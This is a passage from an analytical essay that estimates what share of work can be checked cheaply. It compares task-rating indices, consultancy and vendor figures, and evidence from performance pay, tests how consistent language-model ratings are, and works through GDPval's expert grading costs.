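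Writing has the opposite problem, since verbs for writing count as easy to check. A verb describes what the worker produces, not how anyone will judge it. "Write" covers both receipts and eulogies, but only a receipt has a right answer. Exposure here means exposure to language models, so much of the exposed work involves writing, and counting it as easy could affect a good part of the 72.6%. The classifier can't correct for this, except to the extent that the people who labelled the 500 examples considered more than the verb.

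It is hard to say which error is larger, so 14.5% is neither a lower nor an upper bound on checkable work. It can serve as an estimate for the exposed part of the economy if we assume the errors roughly cancel.

### How the RL Feasibility Index works

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink published their index in May 2026 and have since revised it. It is the only one of these efforts with a separate published verification rating for nearly all O\*NET tasks. They rate how feasible it would be to build a software environment in which an AI system could learn each task by RL, so the verification rating concerns checks used during training. They assume that the system has already learned language, code and general knowledge, and that RL only has to adapt it to the task.

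Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, rates each task in three stages. It first judges whether the task requires substantial physical work. If so, the task scores zero and the rating stops. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call this the physical feasibility gate and justify it by noting that their environments exist only in software. If the task passes, the model describes the main output, how hard it is to verify and the tools needed. It then scores the task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a short justification before each score.

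| Dimension | What a score of 1 means | What a score of 10 means | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rare experts disagree, and there is nothing to inspect | A program can settle the matter | 5.2 |
| Simulability | Practice needs live markets or people with real stakes | The setting is digital and trivially cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | Key information is tacit or bodily | All relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 |
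| Variability | Every instance is unique | All instances have the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions depend on one another | One input leads to one output | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals are rare, late and general | Signals are immediate and specific to each step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Complex proprietary screens that no script can operate | Pure text, code or a machine interface | 6.6 |
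| Tangible output | The quality lies in a process or relationship | A self-contained product that a grader can inspect | 6.6 |

The averages cover the tasks that passed the gate. To get a task's index, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink take the mean of its eight scores and stretch it to a scale from 0 to 100:

index = (mean score − 1) ÷ 9 × 100.

A task with eight scores of 1 gets 0, and one with eight scores of 10 gets 100. Each occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the tasks' importance. The weighting makes almost no difference, since the weighted and unweighted occupation scores correlate at 0.9995.

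### What the index found

Of the 17,893 tasks with valid scores, 43.9% failed the physical gate. The remaining 10,045 averaged 52.0, and the average over all tasks, counting those that failed as zero, was 29.2. An average score of 29 does not mean that 29% of work is trainable, just as an average exam mark of 29 does not mean that 29% of the students passed.

Clerical work scores highest. In the first version of the index, which an older Gemini model scored, data entry keyers ranked first at 71, followed by correspondence clerks and by proofreaders and copy markers at 69. Payroll and timekeeping clerks scored 66. Credit authorizers and brokerage clerks were also in the top ten. Both had been among the five most suitable occupations in the 2018 study, which used human raters and a different questionnaire.

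In the first version, dishwashers, stonemasons, floor layers and carpenters' helpers scored zero because all their tasks failed the gate. In the revised version, 47 occupations score zero. These scores show that nobody can practise the work in software, but not how easily a customer can check it.

The gate also distorts comparisons between occupations with little physical work and other occupations. Mental health counsellors, marriage and family therapists, and substance abuse counsellors all score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation in the revised index. Yet Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use psychotherapy outcomes as their example of contested professional judgement, at the hard-to-verify end of the scale. The most likely explanation is that counselling passes the gate because it mostly takes place through conversation, while zeros for physical tasks pull the median down.

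Weighting the index by wages instead of headcount would probably raise its average, which hints that the share would rise too. Feasibility rises with pay up to the eighth of ten wage bands and then falls, but the best-paid tenth still scores higher than the worst-paid tenth. Much of this pattern may come from the gate, because a good deal of badly paid work is physical, so it is weak evidence about verification itself. Executives score lowest of any level of seniority, which fits the toy economy's assumption that their work is the hardest to check.

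### Deriving a share from the verification scores

The verification scores alone are more useful here than the index. They averaged 5.2, lower than every other dimension except variability, while tangible output averaged 6.6. Most digital tasks produce something a grader can look at, such as a report or a schedule, but looking at it often doesn't settle whether it is good. A merger strategy, for example, is as tangible as a payroll file but harder to check.

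Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also report quartiles for the verification scores. If a score of 7 or more counts as checkable, these imply that between 14% and 28% of all tasks passed the gate and were checkable. Among the tasks that passed, the median score was 5 and the upper quartile was 7, so at least a quarter and at most half scored 7 or more. The tasks that passed make up 56.1% of the total, which gives a range of 0.25 × 56.1% to 0.50 × 56.1%.

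The share depends heavily on the threshold. An upper quartile of 7 also implies that at most a quarter of the tasks that passed scored 8 or more, so a cut-off of 8 would reduce the share to at most 14%. No published figure supports choosing 7 over 8. The scoring instructions define only the two ends of the scale, a program that settles the matter and experts who disagree, so a language model had to interpret the scores in between. A score of 7 has no stated error rate or ratio of checking cost to doing cost, so an estimator can't tell whether a task with that score would meet a definition that includes both.

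The scores are also forecasts, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink instruct the model to consider methods that are available now or plausibly achievable within five years, including AI judges that grade work against rubrics. This is reasonable for an index of future automation. But a legal memo might score 7 because an AI judge with a good rubric should be able to grade it by 2031, even though a client who receives it today still needs a lawyer to read it.

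The range of 14% to 28% is probably too high for what people can check cheaply now, because of the forecast, and too low for all work, because no physical task passes the gate. If every task that failed the gate were cheap to check, the range would be 58% to 72%. Some of those tasks certainly aren't, since nobody can see the wiring inside a finished wall, but the 44-point difference is larger than the original estimate. The calculation also weights every task equally, so it gives a share of the tasks on O\*NET's list, not of wages or working time.

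### The case for averaging

The overall index is a poor measure of checkability, because a task can score high on it even if it can't be checked. A task that scores 1 on verification and 10 on everything else has a mean of 71 ÷ 8 = 8.875, which gives an index of 87.5. No occupation in the first version scored that high.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink weight the dimensions equally because, they argue, each captures a distinct aspect of feasibility and none dominates once a task has passed the gate. They consider a perfectly verifiable task that nobody can simulate no better suited to RL than a perfectly simulable task that nobody can verify. They also want to avoid having experts rank the dimensions arbitrarily, since the dimensions' relative importance may vary between kinds of task.

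This is a good argument for treating the dimensions alike, but it doesn't support averaging them. If failing on either count makes a task unsuitable for RL, both tasks in the comparison should score near zero, yet the average can give each of them 87.5. An index based on a task's lowest score would also treat the dimensions alike, and would give both tasks zero. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink come close to this idea. They describe a simulable setting as a prerequisite for practical RL training, and they have the model predict each task's binding constraint, the dimension on which the task will score lowest. They use that prediction only to flag inconsistent reasoning.

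The extreme case is probably rare, because the eight scores tend to rise and fall together, and a single common factor accounts for 69% of their variation. An index based on the lowest score would probably rank occupations in much the same order, and ranking them is the main use that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have in mind. Estimating a share, however, also depends on how high the scores are, and the lowest of eight scores is always at or below their average.

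### Tacit knowledge

In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) used three language models to score about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on tacit knowledge, which many people associate with uncheckable work. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as intuition or the feel that comes with experience. The models also scored each task, on the same scale, on how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, and whether the human brain has an advantage over neural networks.

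Schaal does not turn the scores into a share of work. A reader would struggle to do so because, as Schaal concedes, the levels from 0 to 2 have no clear interpretation. One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returned usable answers for only about 60% of tasks. Schaal kept the tasks that at least two models had rated.

Schaal reports in one place that tacit knowledge rises with wages and in another that it is the only factor that falls as wages rise. The two statements are compatible if a high score means a task needs little tacit knowledge. That would fit the formula, which adds the tacit-knowledge score to a task's exposure to automation. On that reading, better-paid people do more work that is hard to put into words.

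Even a perfect measure of tacit knowledge would be a poor substitute for a rating of checkability, because it describes how people do the work rather than how others judge it. A mechanic may be unable to explain how they hear that a wheel bearing is failing, but once the bearing is out, anyone can see whether they were right. A demographer can write down every step of a population forecast, but it will still take decades to find out whether the forecast was good.

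### Including the cost of checking and liability

The estimate that comes closest to counting the cost of acceptance checks is in *The Distillation of Work* (2026), by the consultancy Seampoint. It covers 18,898 tasks and 148 million US workers, and aims to establish which work an organisation can safely delegate to AI. It considers four constraints: the consequences of an error, the cost of verification, the need for an accountable or physically present human, and physical work in unpredictable settings. For verification, the raters considered whether someone can double-check an AI's output without redoing all the work, which is nearly the definition of a checkable task.

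Seampoint concludes that organisations can now readily delegate work worth 15.7% of US wages, or $1.6 trillion a year. Core tasks that cost far less to check than to do, such as payment processing and data extraction, account for 10.0 percentage points of this. The other 5.7 points come from time saved on coordination, such as scheduling meetings and sorting email.

O\*NET lists little coordination work. Seampoint's *The Backstory Behind "The Distillation of Work"* describes how the consultancy filled this gap by adding thousands of coordination tasks and estimating their share of each occupation's work, from 5% to 75%. Adding them makes sense because coordination work such as email takes up a good part of an office worker's day, and much of it is easy to check. But the result depends on estimates that no outsider can compare with O\*NET's survey data.

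Seampoint also gives a larger total of 31.8% of wages. The additional 16.1 percentage points are the value of time saved when people work alongside AI, so they don't increase the share of work that is checkable. For work that an expert must verify throughout, Seampoint assumes that AI saves 15%, 30% or 50% of the time, worth $0.52 trillion, $1.04 trillion or $1.74 trillion. Dividing each amount by its percentage gives a wage bill of about $3.5 trillion, or 34% of all wages. The same calculation for work in which AI prepares material and a human must decide gives about $2.2 trillion, or 22%.

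These derived figures are more informative about checking than the headline figure. By Seampoint's ratings, core work that is cheap to check and otherwise safe to delegate accounts for 10% of wages, while work that an expert must check accounts for more than three times as much.

Even so, the 10% isn't the share of tasks that are cheap to check, because a task must satisfy all four constraints to be included. If software could verify the loads in a structural drawing in seconds but the law required a licensed engineer to stamp it, Seampoint would exclude the task for a reason unrelated to checking. The 10% also includes some tasks that don't need verification because mistakes do little harm, and these may or may not be cheap to check.

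Seampoint used several language models to rate the tasks, and it publishes its categories and results. But it offers the full method and the task ratings only to partners, so outsiders can't find out how it categorized a particular task. They also can't repeat the work with a different definition, as they could with the public scores from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink. Seampoint is also an advisory firm that helps companies decide what to delegate, though that is no reason to dismiss its estimate.

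### A vendor's estimate

The data vendor Pareto gives the most pessimistic figure. In *90% of human expertise is not verifiable*, it estimates that about 90% of expert work depends on human judgement with subjective criteria, and that even in mathematics and programming, only about 20% of an expert's routine work can be checked deterministically. Pareto describes these figures as approximate averages across its own projects in healthcare, law, accounting, software engineering and data science. The 90% figure also has the least support, because Pareto does not report the number of projects or experts, how it classified the work, or how much the figures varied. Readers therefore cannot examine or repeat its method.

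The projects are also unlikely to be typical of expert work. Pareto supplies training data to AI developers, who have little reason to pay experts for tasks that software can already generate and score. Pareto argues in its article that easily checked training data will soon become a commodity and that the future lies in work that depends on judgement, so a high figure supports its commercial case. The article's title also claims more than the text does, since work with subjective criteria isn't necessarily unverifiable. An expert can often judge such work with a rubric at moderate cost.

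The 20% figure for mathematics and programming is more plausible than it may sound because it covers an expert's whole workflow, including choosing what to build. A rater who considered only the finished program would give a much higher figure.

Pareto reports that a single training task can take an expert 30 to 40 hours to build, and that in one data-science project about 70% of tasks needed adjusting because they were too easy or too hard for AI models. To make a task gradable, designers often specify the format and steps so closely that it tests instruction-following and leaves little room for judgement. Anyone who rates tasks for checkability can make the same mistake. A rater who imagines "prepare a market analysis" with a fixed template and given data could judge it cheap to check, even though the real task may not be.

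### What each number is a share of

Most of the figures that describe a share of all work lie between 9% and 28%, but their similarity is mostly coincidence. Brynjolfsson's percentile cut-off would have kept that figure near a tenth however measurable the work was. The others are low partly because they exclude physical work, each for its own reason. Washing dishes is among the easiest work in the economy to check, but it falls within the 80% of wages that Acemoglu did not rate, fails Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's gate, and would probably fail Seampoint's physical constraint. An estimate of acceptance checks that included such work could be several times higher without contradicting any of these figures.

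| Source | Figure | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson | $713 billion, about 9% | All US wages | Tasks in the top tenth for machine-learning suitability that also rate above 4 out of 5 for measurability |
| Acemoglu | 72.6% | Wages for tasks exposed to AI | Tasks with an observed outcome and a simple rule for reaching it |
| Acemoglu | About 14.5% (derived) | All US wages | The same tasks, with the unexposed 80% of wages left unrated |
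| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | 14% to 28% (derived) | O\*NET tasks, all weighted equally | Non-physical tasks that score 7 or more out of 10 for verification, allowing for five years of progress |
| Seampoint | 10.0% | All US wages | Core tasks that are cheap to check, or harmless if wrong, and otherwise safe to delegate |
| Seampoint | 15.7% | All US wages | The same tasks plus time saved on coordination |
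| Pareto | About 10% (the remainder after its 90%) | Expert work in the vendor's own projects | Work that does not depend on subjective human judgement |

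## Testing the ratings

Language models produced many of the ratings behind these figures, and a model will score any task, even without a sound basis for the score. Anyone estimating the share therefore needs evidence that a rating reflects something about the work. The easiest way to get such evidence is to have other models rate the same tasks.

### Agreement between models

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tested the RL Feasibility Index by giving GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 the same tasks and instructions as Gemini 3.8 Flash and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.868 to 0.898 across tasks and 0.965 to 0.971 across occupations. The occupation correlations are higher because each occupation's score averages about twenty tasks, so errors in opposite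 directions partly cancel. The task correlations matter more here because a checkable share depends on classifying individual tasks.

The correlations between the models' scores overstate how closely the models agree about digital tasks, because they also reflect agreement about which tasks are physical. Each model gave zero to 43% or 44% of the tasks, nearly all for being physical, and each pair of models agreed on whether a task was physical for 94% or 95% of tasks. The published averages and spreads imply that this agreement alone would produce a correlation of about 0.73, even if the models' scores for digital tasks were unrelated. The actual correlations are higher, so the models presumably agree about digital tasks too, but it is unclear how closely.

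The correlations also describe the whole index, and verification is only one of its eight dimensions. An average of eight scores is usually more reliable than any one of them, and some qualities are harder to rate than others. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) used fourteen models to rate Chinese job advertisements. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a single model's reliability was 0.92 for manual skill, 0.81 for exposure to language models and only 0.57 for "human complementarity", on which handling customer complaints scores high. Rating whether experts would agree that a legal memo is good seems more like rating human complementarity than rating manual skill, so verification scores are probably less reliable than the index as a whole.

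Exposure ratings have done much worse. For *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three models apply Eloundou and colleagues' exposure instructions to identical tasks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report that the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and that average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, another rated 51% as high risk, and the models' rankings barely correlated. For example, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

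These differences also affected economic estimates. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate AI's effect on employment in US counties, they found a statistically significant fall with one model's ratings and a rise that could have been due to chance with another's. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin suggests that the models may disagree because "exposure" has no settled meaning, in which case better models would not resolve the disagreement. Checkability ratings have the same weakness whenever raters have to guess the standard, the judge and the deadline.

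In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) examined what makes ratings change. They had nine models rate how far AI could help with 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups. Asking the same model again barely affected the order of the ratings, with a reliability of 0.96 for one model and 0.89 for another. Rewording the instructions reduced reliability to 0.85. Reliability across different versions of Google's models was 0.75, about the same as across models from different companies, so upgrading to the next Gemini may change the ranking as much as switching to a competitor's model.

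Changing the form of the question affected the ratings even more than changing the model. Henseke and colleagues normally asked for the probability that a task belonged in each exposure category. When they used Eloundou and colleagues' original instructions, which ask for a single category, the model's ratings correlated at only 0.57 with its usual ones. The correlation between any two of the nine models answering the usual question was higher.

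A small difference of opinion can change a single label completely but moves an average of eight ten-point scores only slightly, which probably explains part of the gap between Yin and colleagues' results and the index's. The gate also determines much of the index's ranking before detailed scoring begins. The good agreement therefore comes partly from the index's design, and an estimator who turns one of its dimensions into a yes-or-no label loses some of that advantage.

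### Why a stable ranking does not give a stable share

Suppose two models score ten tasks for verification, and the estimator counts a task as checkable if it scores 7 or more. Model B scores every task one point higher than Model A does.

| Rater | Scores, from the hardest task to check to the easiest | Checkable share |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 30% |
| Model B | 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 70% |

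The two models' ratings correlate perfectly, yet one model's share is more than twice the other's. Lowering Model A's cut-off from 7 to 6 has the same effect. The change is so large because four of the ten tasks are rated just below the cut-off.

Many real tasks are in that position too. Verification scores for the tasks that passed the index's gate average 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 15% of all O\*NET tasks are both digital and checkable at a cut-off of 7, about 25% at a cut-off of 6, and about 8% at a cut-off of 8. The task scores are public, so anyone making an estimate can count the tasks that meet a cut-off instead of assuming a bell curve.

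The models' average ratings also differ by nearly as much as in the example. Among tasks that passed the gate, the average index was 59.6 for GLM-5.3, 52.0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 52.1 for GPT-5.6 Luna. A gap of 7.6 points on the 100-point index equals about 0.7 of a point on each ten-point scale. If GLM-5.3's verification ratings were higher by that much, they would put the share at about 22% instead of 15%, even though its ranking of occupations is nearly identical to Gemini's.

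Henseke and colleagues found the same pattern in their British data. The nine models' rankings correlated at 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of jobs with an exposure above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. Under a stricter definition, which required AI to save half of a task's time instead of a quarter, the share fell from 29% to 4%, but the two rankings of workers still correlated at 0.91.

Henseke and colleagues responded by using only each job's rank in their later analysis. Ranks are enough for a question such as whether pay has fallen in more exposed jobs, but a share is an absolute level and can't be estimated from ranks alone. Anyone estimating a share can still follow their other practice of repeating the whole calculation with each model's ratings and publishing every result.

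Publishing the spread still would not reveal errors that all the models share. In the British study, averaging nine models' ratings raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96, but only because their separate errors cancelled out. Language models learn from much of the same text. If that text makes contracts seem easier to check than they are, every model may rate them too high, and their agreement will look like accuracy. Yin and colleagues object more generally that using AI to measure what AI can do is circular. Their objection applies fairly strongly to the index's verification scores, which already allow for future AI judges.

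### Comparison with exposure

If checkability is a distinct property, a good rating of it should also differ from ratings of other properties, such as exposure. Eloundou and colleagues labelled a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Their most widely used score gives a task 1 if a language model alone is enough, 0.5 if the model needs additional software, and 0 otherwise.

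Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that the RL Feasibility Index correlates at 0.912 with GPT-4's exposure ratings across 894 occupations, and at 0.854 with the human ratings from the same study. When they recalculated both measures using only the tasks that pass the gate, the correlation with GPT-4's ratings fell to 0.379, and the correlation with the human ratings practically disappeared, at −0.102. The original correlations were high largely because both measures give low scores to physical work.

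Some of the fall could be a statistical artefact, since removing physical tasks leaves less variation for the two measures to share. When the exposure score gives full weight to tasks needing additional software, 294 of the remaining 847 occupations have the maximum score, and the correlation drops to 0.005. The half-weight score has more room to vary, with a median of 0.53, but its correlation with the index is still modest.

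The occupations on which the measures disagree make the result easier to believe. Among those whose work is mostly digital, editors, writers and physicists have high exposure but a low index. A language model can help an editor revise a chapter in half the time, but that doesn't make it easier to tell whether the revision is an improvement. Power plant operators and air traffic controllers have low exposure but a high index. A chatbot saves them little time, but instruments soon show the results of their work.

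Exposure is therefore a poor stand-in for checkability within office work. Eloundou and colleagues' definition requires that quality not fall, so their raters had to assume that somebody could judge quality, but they did not rate how hard judging it would be. Timing may also explain some of the difference. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes the exposure ratings as a measure of what a language model could do in early 2023, whereas the index looks five years ahead.

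A low correlation with exposure does not show that the index is right, because random numbers would also be unrelated to exposure. The comparison also uses the whole index rather than the verification scores alone. Those scores would probably give a similar result, since verification contributes more than most dimensions to the factor the eight scores share. The result also depends on who rated exposure. For medical transcriptionists, GPT-4's ratings average 0.87 and the human ratings 0.23, using the same definition.

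There is no accepted measure of automation to test the ratings against. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared several measures of how easily AI could automate each occupation. The two AI measures that agreed best were Brynjolfsson and colleagues' suitability scores and a measure that links AI benchmarks to human abilities. Each explained only 8% of the variation in the other, a correlation of about 0.28. The other AI measures were unrelated to one another. Eloundou and colleagues had not yet released their data, so Epoch AI left out their scores.

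When exposure measures do agree, the reason may be trivial. Rai concludes in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that two of the most cited scores, one of them GPT-4's, largely measure how much thinking a job involves. Checkability ratings could have the same problem. Someone estimating checkability could test for it by trying to predict the ratings from a simple measure of whether people do the job at a desk. If the predictions are accurate, the ratings contain little information about checking.

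### Evidence from how employers pay

Ratings can be tested against behaviour, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a task. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) did this for exposure scores in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, which surveyed US workers about which of their tasks they use AI for. The scores explained 5% to 53% of the differences in AI use between occupations, depending on the measure. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of rules on data privacy and compliance.

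No survey records how much checking costs, but the way employers pay people gives some evidence of it. A firm that pays per garment must be able to count garments. Economists therefore tend to assume that monitoring is cheap in jobs with incentive pay, and Bronars and Moore made this a main hypothesis of a study of such jobs for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the assumption holds, the share of jobs with performance pay gives a rough idea of how much work employers can measure.

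In *Performance Pay and Wage Inequality*, Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent (2008) used a long-running survey of American families to estimate the share of jobs with performance pay. They counted any job in which the worker had ever received a bonus, a commission or a piece rate. This share rose from about 35% in the late 1970s to about 45% in the 1990s. Their sample covered 3,053 male heads of household working in the private sector, so it provides little evidence about jobs held mostly by women. By 2013, jobs with performance-related pay accounted for nearly two-fifths of all hours worked in the United States, and their share had been declining.

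Lemieux and colleagues' definition is broad because it includes any bonus. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts pay as incentive-based only if it depends at least partly on production, sales or output, as commissions and piece rates do. It classifies bonuses as nonproduction bonuses if no formula ties them to a worker's own productivity, as with profit sharing and holiday bonuses. This narrower definition is closer to pay for a measured result, since some of the bonuses that Lemieux and colleagues counted may depend on the whole firm's profits or a manager's opinion.

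Paying by output can have large effects where it is practical. In a 2000 study, the economist Edward Lazear followed Safelite, a windshield replacement company, as it moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest from the company attracting and keeping faster installers.

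Counting windshields doesn't show how well they were fitted, though. An installer who hurries may leave a gap that leaks in the first heavy rain. Safelite dealt with this by making installers redo faulty work without pay, which was practical because faults tended to appear soon and the company knew who had fitted each windshield. Where faults take years to appear, an employer can pay by quantity while knowing very little about quality. An adviser on commission, for example, is paid for each pension sold, whether or not it suits the customer. Economists who study jobs with several tasks have long warned that paying by quantity draws effort away from whatever the employer doesn't measure.

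Performance pay can therefore make work look easier to check than it is. In Lemieux and colleagues' data, it was most common among sales workers (78%), and more common in professional and managerial jobs than among craftsmen (30%). Yet a customer can often see whether a carpenter has hung a door properly, while it may take years to tell whether a manager's decisions were good.

Lemieux and colleagues' own model explains how this can happen. In it, a firm adopts performance pay when

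value of extra effort × variation in ability ≥ cost of monitoring,

where the variation is among workers who look alike when the firm hires them. Suppose that monitoring a payroll clerk costs $500 a year, but clerks differ so little that performance pay would gain the firm only $300. Monitoring an executive costs $20,000, but the gain is $100,000. The firm will pay the clerk a fixed wage and the executive by results, although the clerk's work is far cheaper to check.

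Employers have other reasons to pay by the hour for work they could measure. Lemieux and colleagues found much less performance pay among workers with union contracts. Firms that keep their staff for many years can reward good work with promotions and pensions instead. Piece rates were more common in the United States around 1900 than they are now, especially in women's jobs, and the economic historian Claudia Goldin attributed the difference between women's and men's jobs to higher turnover among women. These reasons have little to do with how easily an employer can judge the work. Performance pay has also declined recently even though computers have made output much easier to record, which is further evidence that monitoring costs aren't decisive.

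An estimator can still use pay data to test a rating of acceptance checks. If the rating put piece-rate jobs no higher than other jobs, the estimator would have to explain why. But the 45% is not an estimate of the checkable share, because it leaves out all the checkable work that people do for a fixed wage and includes jobs whose results nobody can check cheaply.

### Timing real checks

A direct test would measure how long people take to check real work and how often they misjudge it. OpenAI's GDPval timed reviews, but only of office tasks that professionals had picked themselves. Estimating the share for the whole economy would require a random sample of work.

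The researchers could draw 400 tasks from O\*NET, giving each a chance of selection proportional to the wages paid for it. The proportion of sampled tasks that are cheap to check would then estimate their share of the wage bill, with no further weighting. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, and halving it would take 1,600 tasks.

To find people who do each task, the researchers could adapt Bick and colleagues' survey, in which workers give their occupation, see a list of its ten most important activities and select the ones they regularly perform. Workers who do a sampled task would each supply a recent piece of work and record how long it took. Five pieces per task, from different workplaces, would give a total of 2,000. For dishwashing or bricklaying, the checker would have to visit the workplace.

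Two people who normally judge such work would then check each piece independently, using their usual tools and stopping when they were ready to accept or reject it. The researchers would record how long each check took, the verdict and whether the checkers agreed. For comparison, another expert would do the task from scratch and use the result to judge the original, with no time limit. If the outcome won't be known for years, as with a population forecast, the researchers would record the expected wait and count the task as expensive to check.

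Most finished work is acceptable, so the researchers would also have to plant faults in about half of the pieces to learn how often checkers miss them. Five pieces per task are too few to estimate an error rate for each task, but the researchers could sort the tasks into ten broad groups. Each group would have about 100 faulty pieces and 200 checks of them, enough to measure a miss rate of 5% to within about 3 percentage points. A bad judgement in a merger strategy is much harder to plant than a wrong figure in a payroll file, so the study would probably overstate the accuracy of checking for work like merger strategy.

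GDPval tasks took an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review. At those rates, 4,000 checks would take about 7,300 hours and redoing 2,000 pieces of work would take about 13,500 hours. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost roughly $2.1 million, and recruitment, site visits and legal agreements might double that. Many tasks are shorter than GDPval's, which would lower the cost.

Getting hold of the work may be harder than paying for the checks. Few therapists could hand over recordings of their sessions, and few companies would release a merger plan. If the researchers replaced those who refused with willing participants, they would probably sample too much routine work and overstate the checkable share. They would do better to report refusals by occupation and calculate the share twice, once with all the missing tasks counted as checkable and once with none.

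The results would also make the existing ratings more useful by replacing the arbitrary cut-off with measured rates. Suppose 80% of the sampled tasks with a verification score of 8 proved cheap to check, but only 30% of those with a score of 5. Researchers could apply the rate for each score to the thousands of tasks that nobody had timed. Two models should then produce similar estimates of the overall share even if one tends to give higher scores, because each would have its own conversion rates.

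## Measuring the cost of checking AI's work

No one has yet measured how long checking takes across a random sample of work, so the best evidence comes from projects that paid people to judge AI output. These projects recorded actual hours, verdicts and disagreements, which raters can only guess at. Most of these records come from office work and programming.

### How experts graded GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval has the most detailed record of the cost of checking AI's work. It covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year, nearly 30% of the wage bill implied by Seampoint's figures. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's O\*NET tasks were digital.

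Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. In one, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces, a touring band's audio technician has to produce a one-page stage plot with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Anyone can check that the number of microphones on the plot matches the request, but only someone who has worked on stages can judge whether a crew could set up from it in a hurry.

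For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked a set of unlabelled deliverables, some made by AI and some by people. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its name. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three experts graded every attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about a working year. At the wages used in GDPval, roughly $47 an hour, that grading costs at least $94,000.

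The experts' 71% rate of agreement, mentioned earlier, is only about two-fifths of the way from chance to full agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues counted 1 when two experts reached the same verdict, 0.5 when only one of them called a tie, and 0 when they chose opposite sides, so a grader who tossed a coin would average 50%. When different experts re-rated the attempts on which GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings reversed the original verdict. A firm that pays for an hour or more of an expert's time therefore still runs a fair risk that another expert would reach a different verdict.

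OpenAI also built an automatic grader out of GPT-5 because expert grading was expensive. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time. After subtracting the agreement expected by chance, that is about three-quarters of the rate at which experts agreed with each other. A run costs far less than an hour of an expert's time, but the grader works from a rubric that one trained expert wrote and another reviewed. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as the task needing internet access or the grader handling sounds other than speech poorly.

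The grader agreed least with the experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because language models tend to favour their own output. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell apart from a professional's. This second pattern is more worrying for anyone who hopes to check work this way, because differences become harder for both people and software to judge as AI output approaches professional quality.

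### What review time does to the savings

The calculation of GDPval's time savings given earlier lets an expert try the AI once and then redo any failure by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *w*, the expert reviews 1/*w* attempts on average, so

time per task = (AI time + review time) ÷ *w*.

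GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per attempt and won 39% of the time. Adding 109 minutes of review brings each attempt to 113.5 minutes, and dividing by 0.39 gives an average of 291 minutes per task. An unaided person takes 404 minutes, so working with GPT-5 is 1.39 times as fast. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, and an expert who persisted with it would need 882 minutes, more than twice as long as doing the job alone. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it overestimates the AI's usefulness on tasks it can't do at all and underestimates it where the expert learns to write a better request.

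If a person reviews all of its work, a model that won every comparison would still need 113.5 minutes per task, so it could make the work at most 3.6 times faster. A person's work on the average task costs $361 and a review costs $86, so the same model could cut the cost by at most a factor of about 4.2.

These limits assume a 109-minute review, which may be longer than a manager would need. That is how long an expert took when new to a task, including time to read the request and any reference files. A manager who had assigned the work would already know much of that material and wouldn't have a second version to compare. If the review took half as long, the limit would rise to almost 7. But the calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.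 A hurried reviewer would miss more of these mistakes.

GDPval scores have since risen a great deal. When the test came out in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with human work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, without specifying whether experts or software did the grading. If a tie counts as success and the other times stay the same, an expert who tries GPT-5.5 once and redoes its failures would need about 175 minutes per task, 2.3 times as fast as working alone. Review would take up 62% of the expert's and the AI's combined time, up from 30% with GPT-5. Part of that increase comes from counting ties, which the GPT-5 calculation did not, but review's share also rises because an AI that fails less often leaves less work to redo.

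### When AI models do the grading

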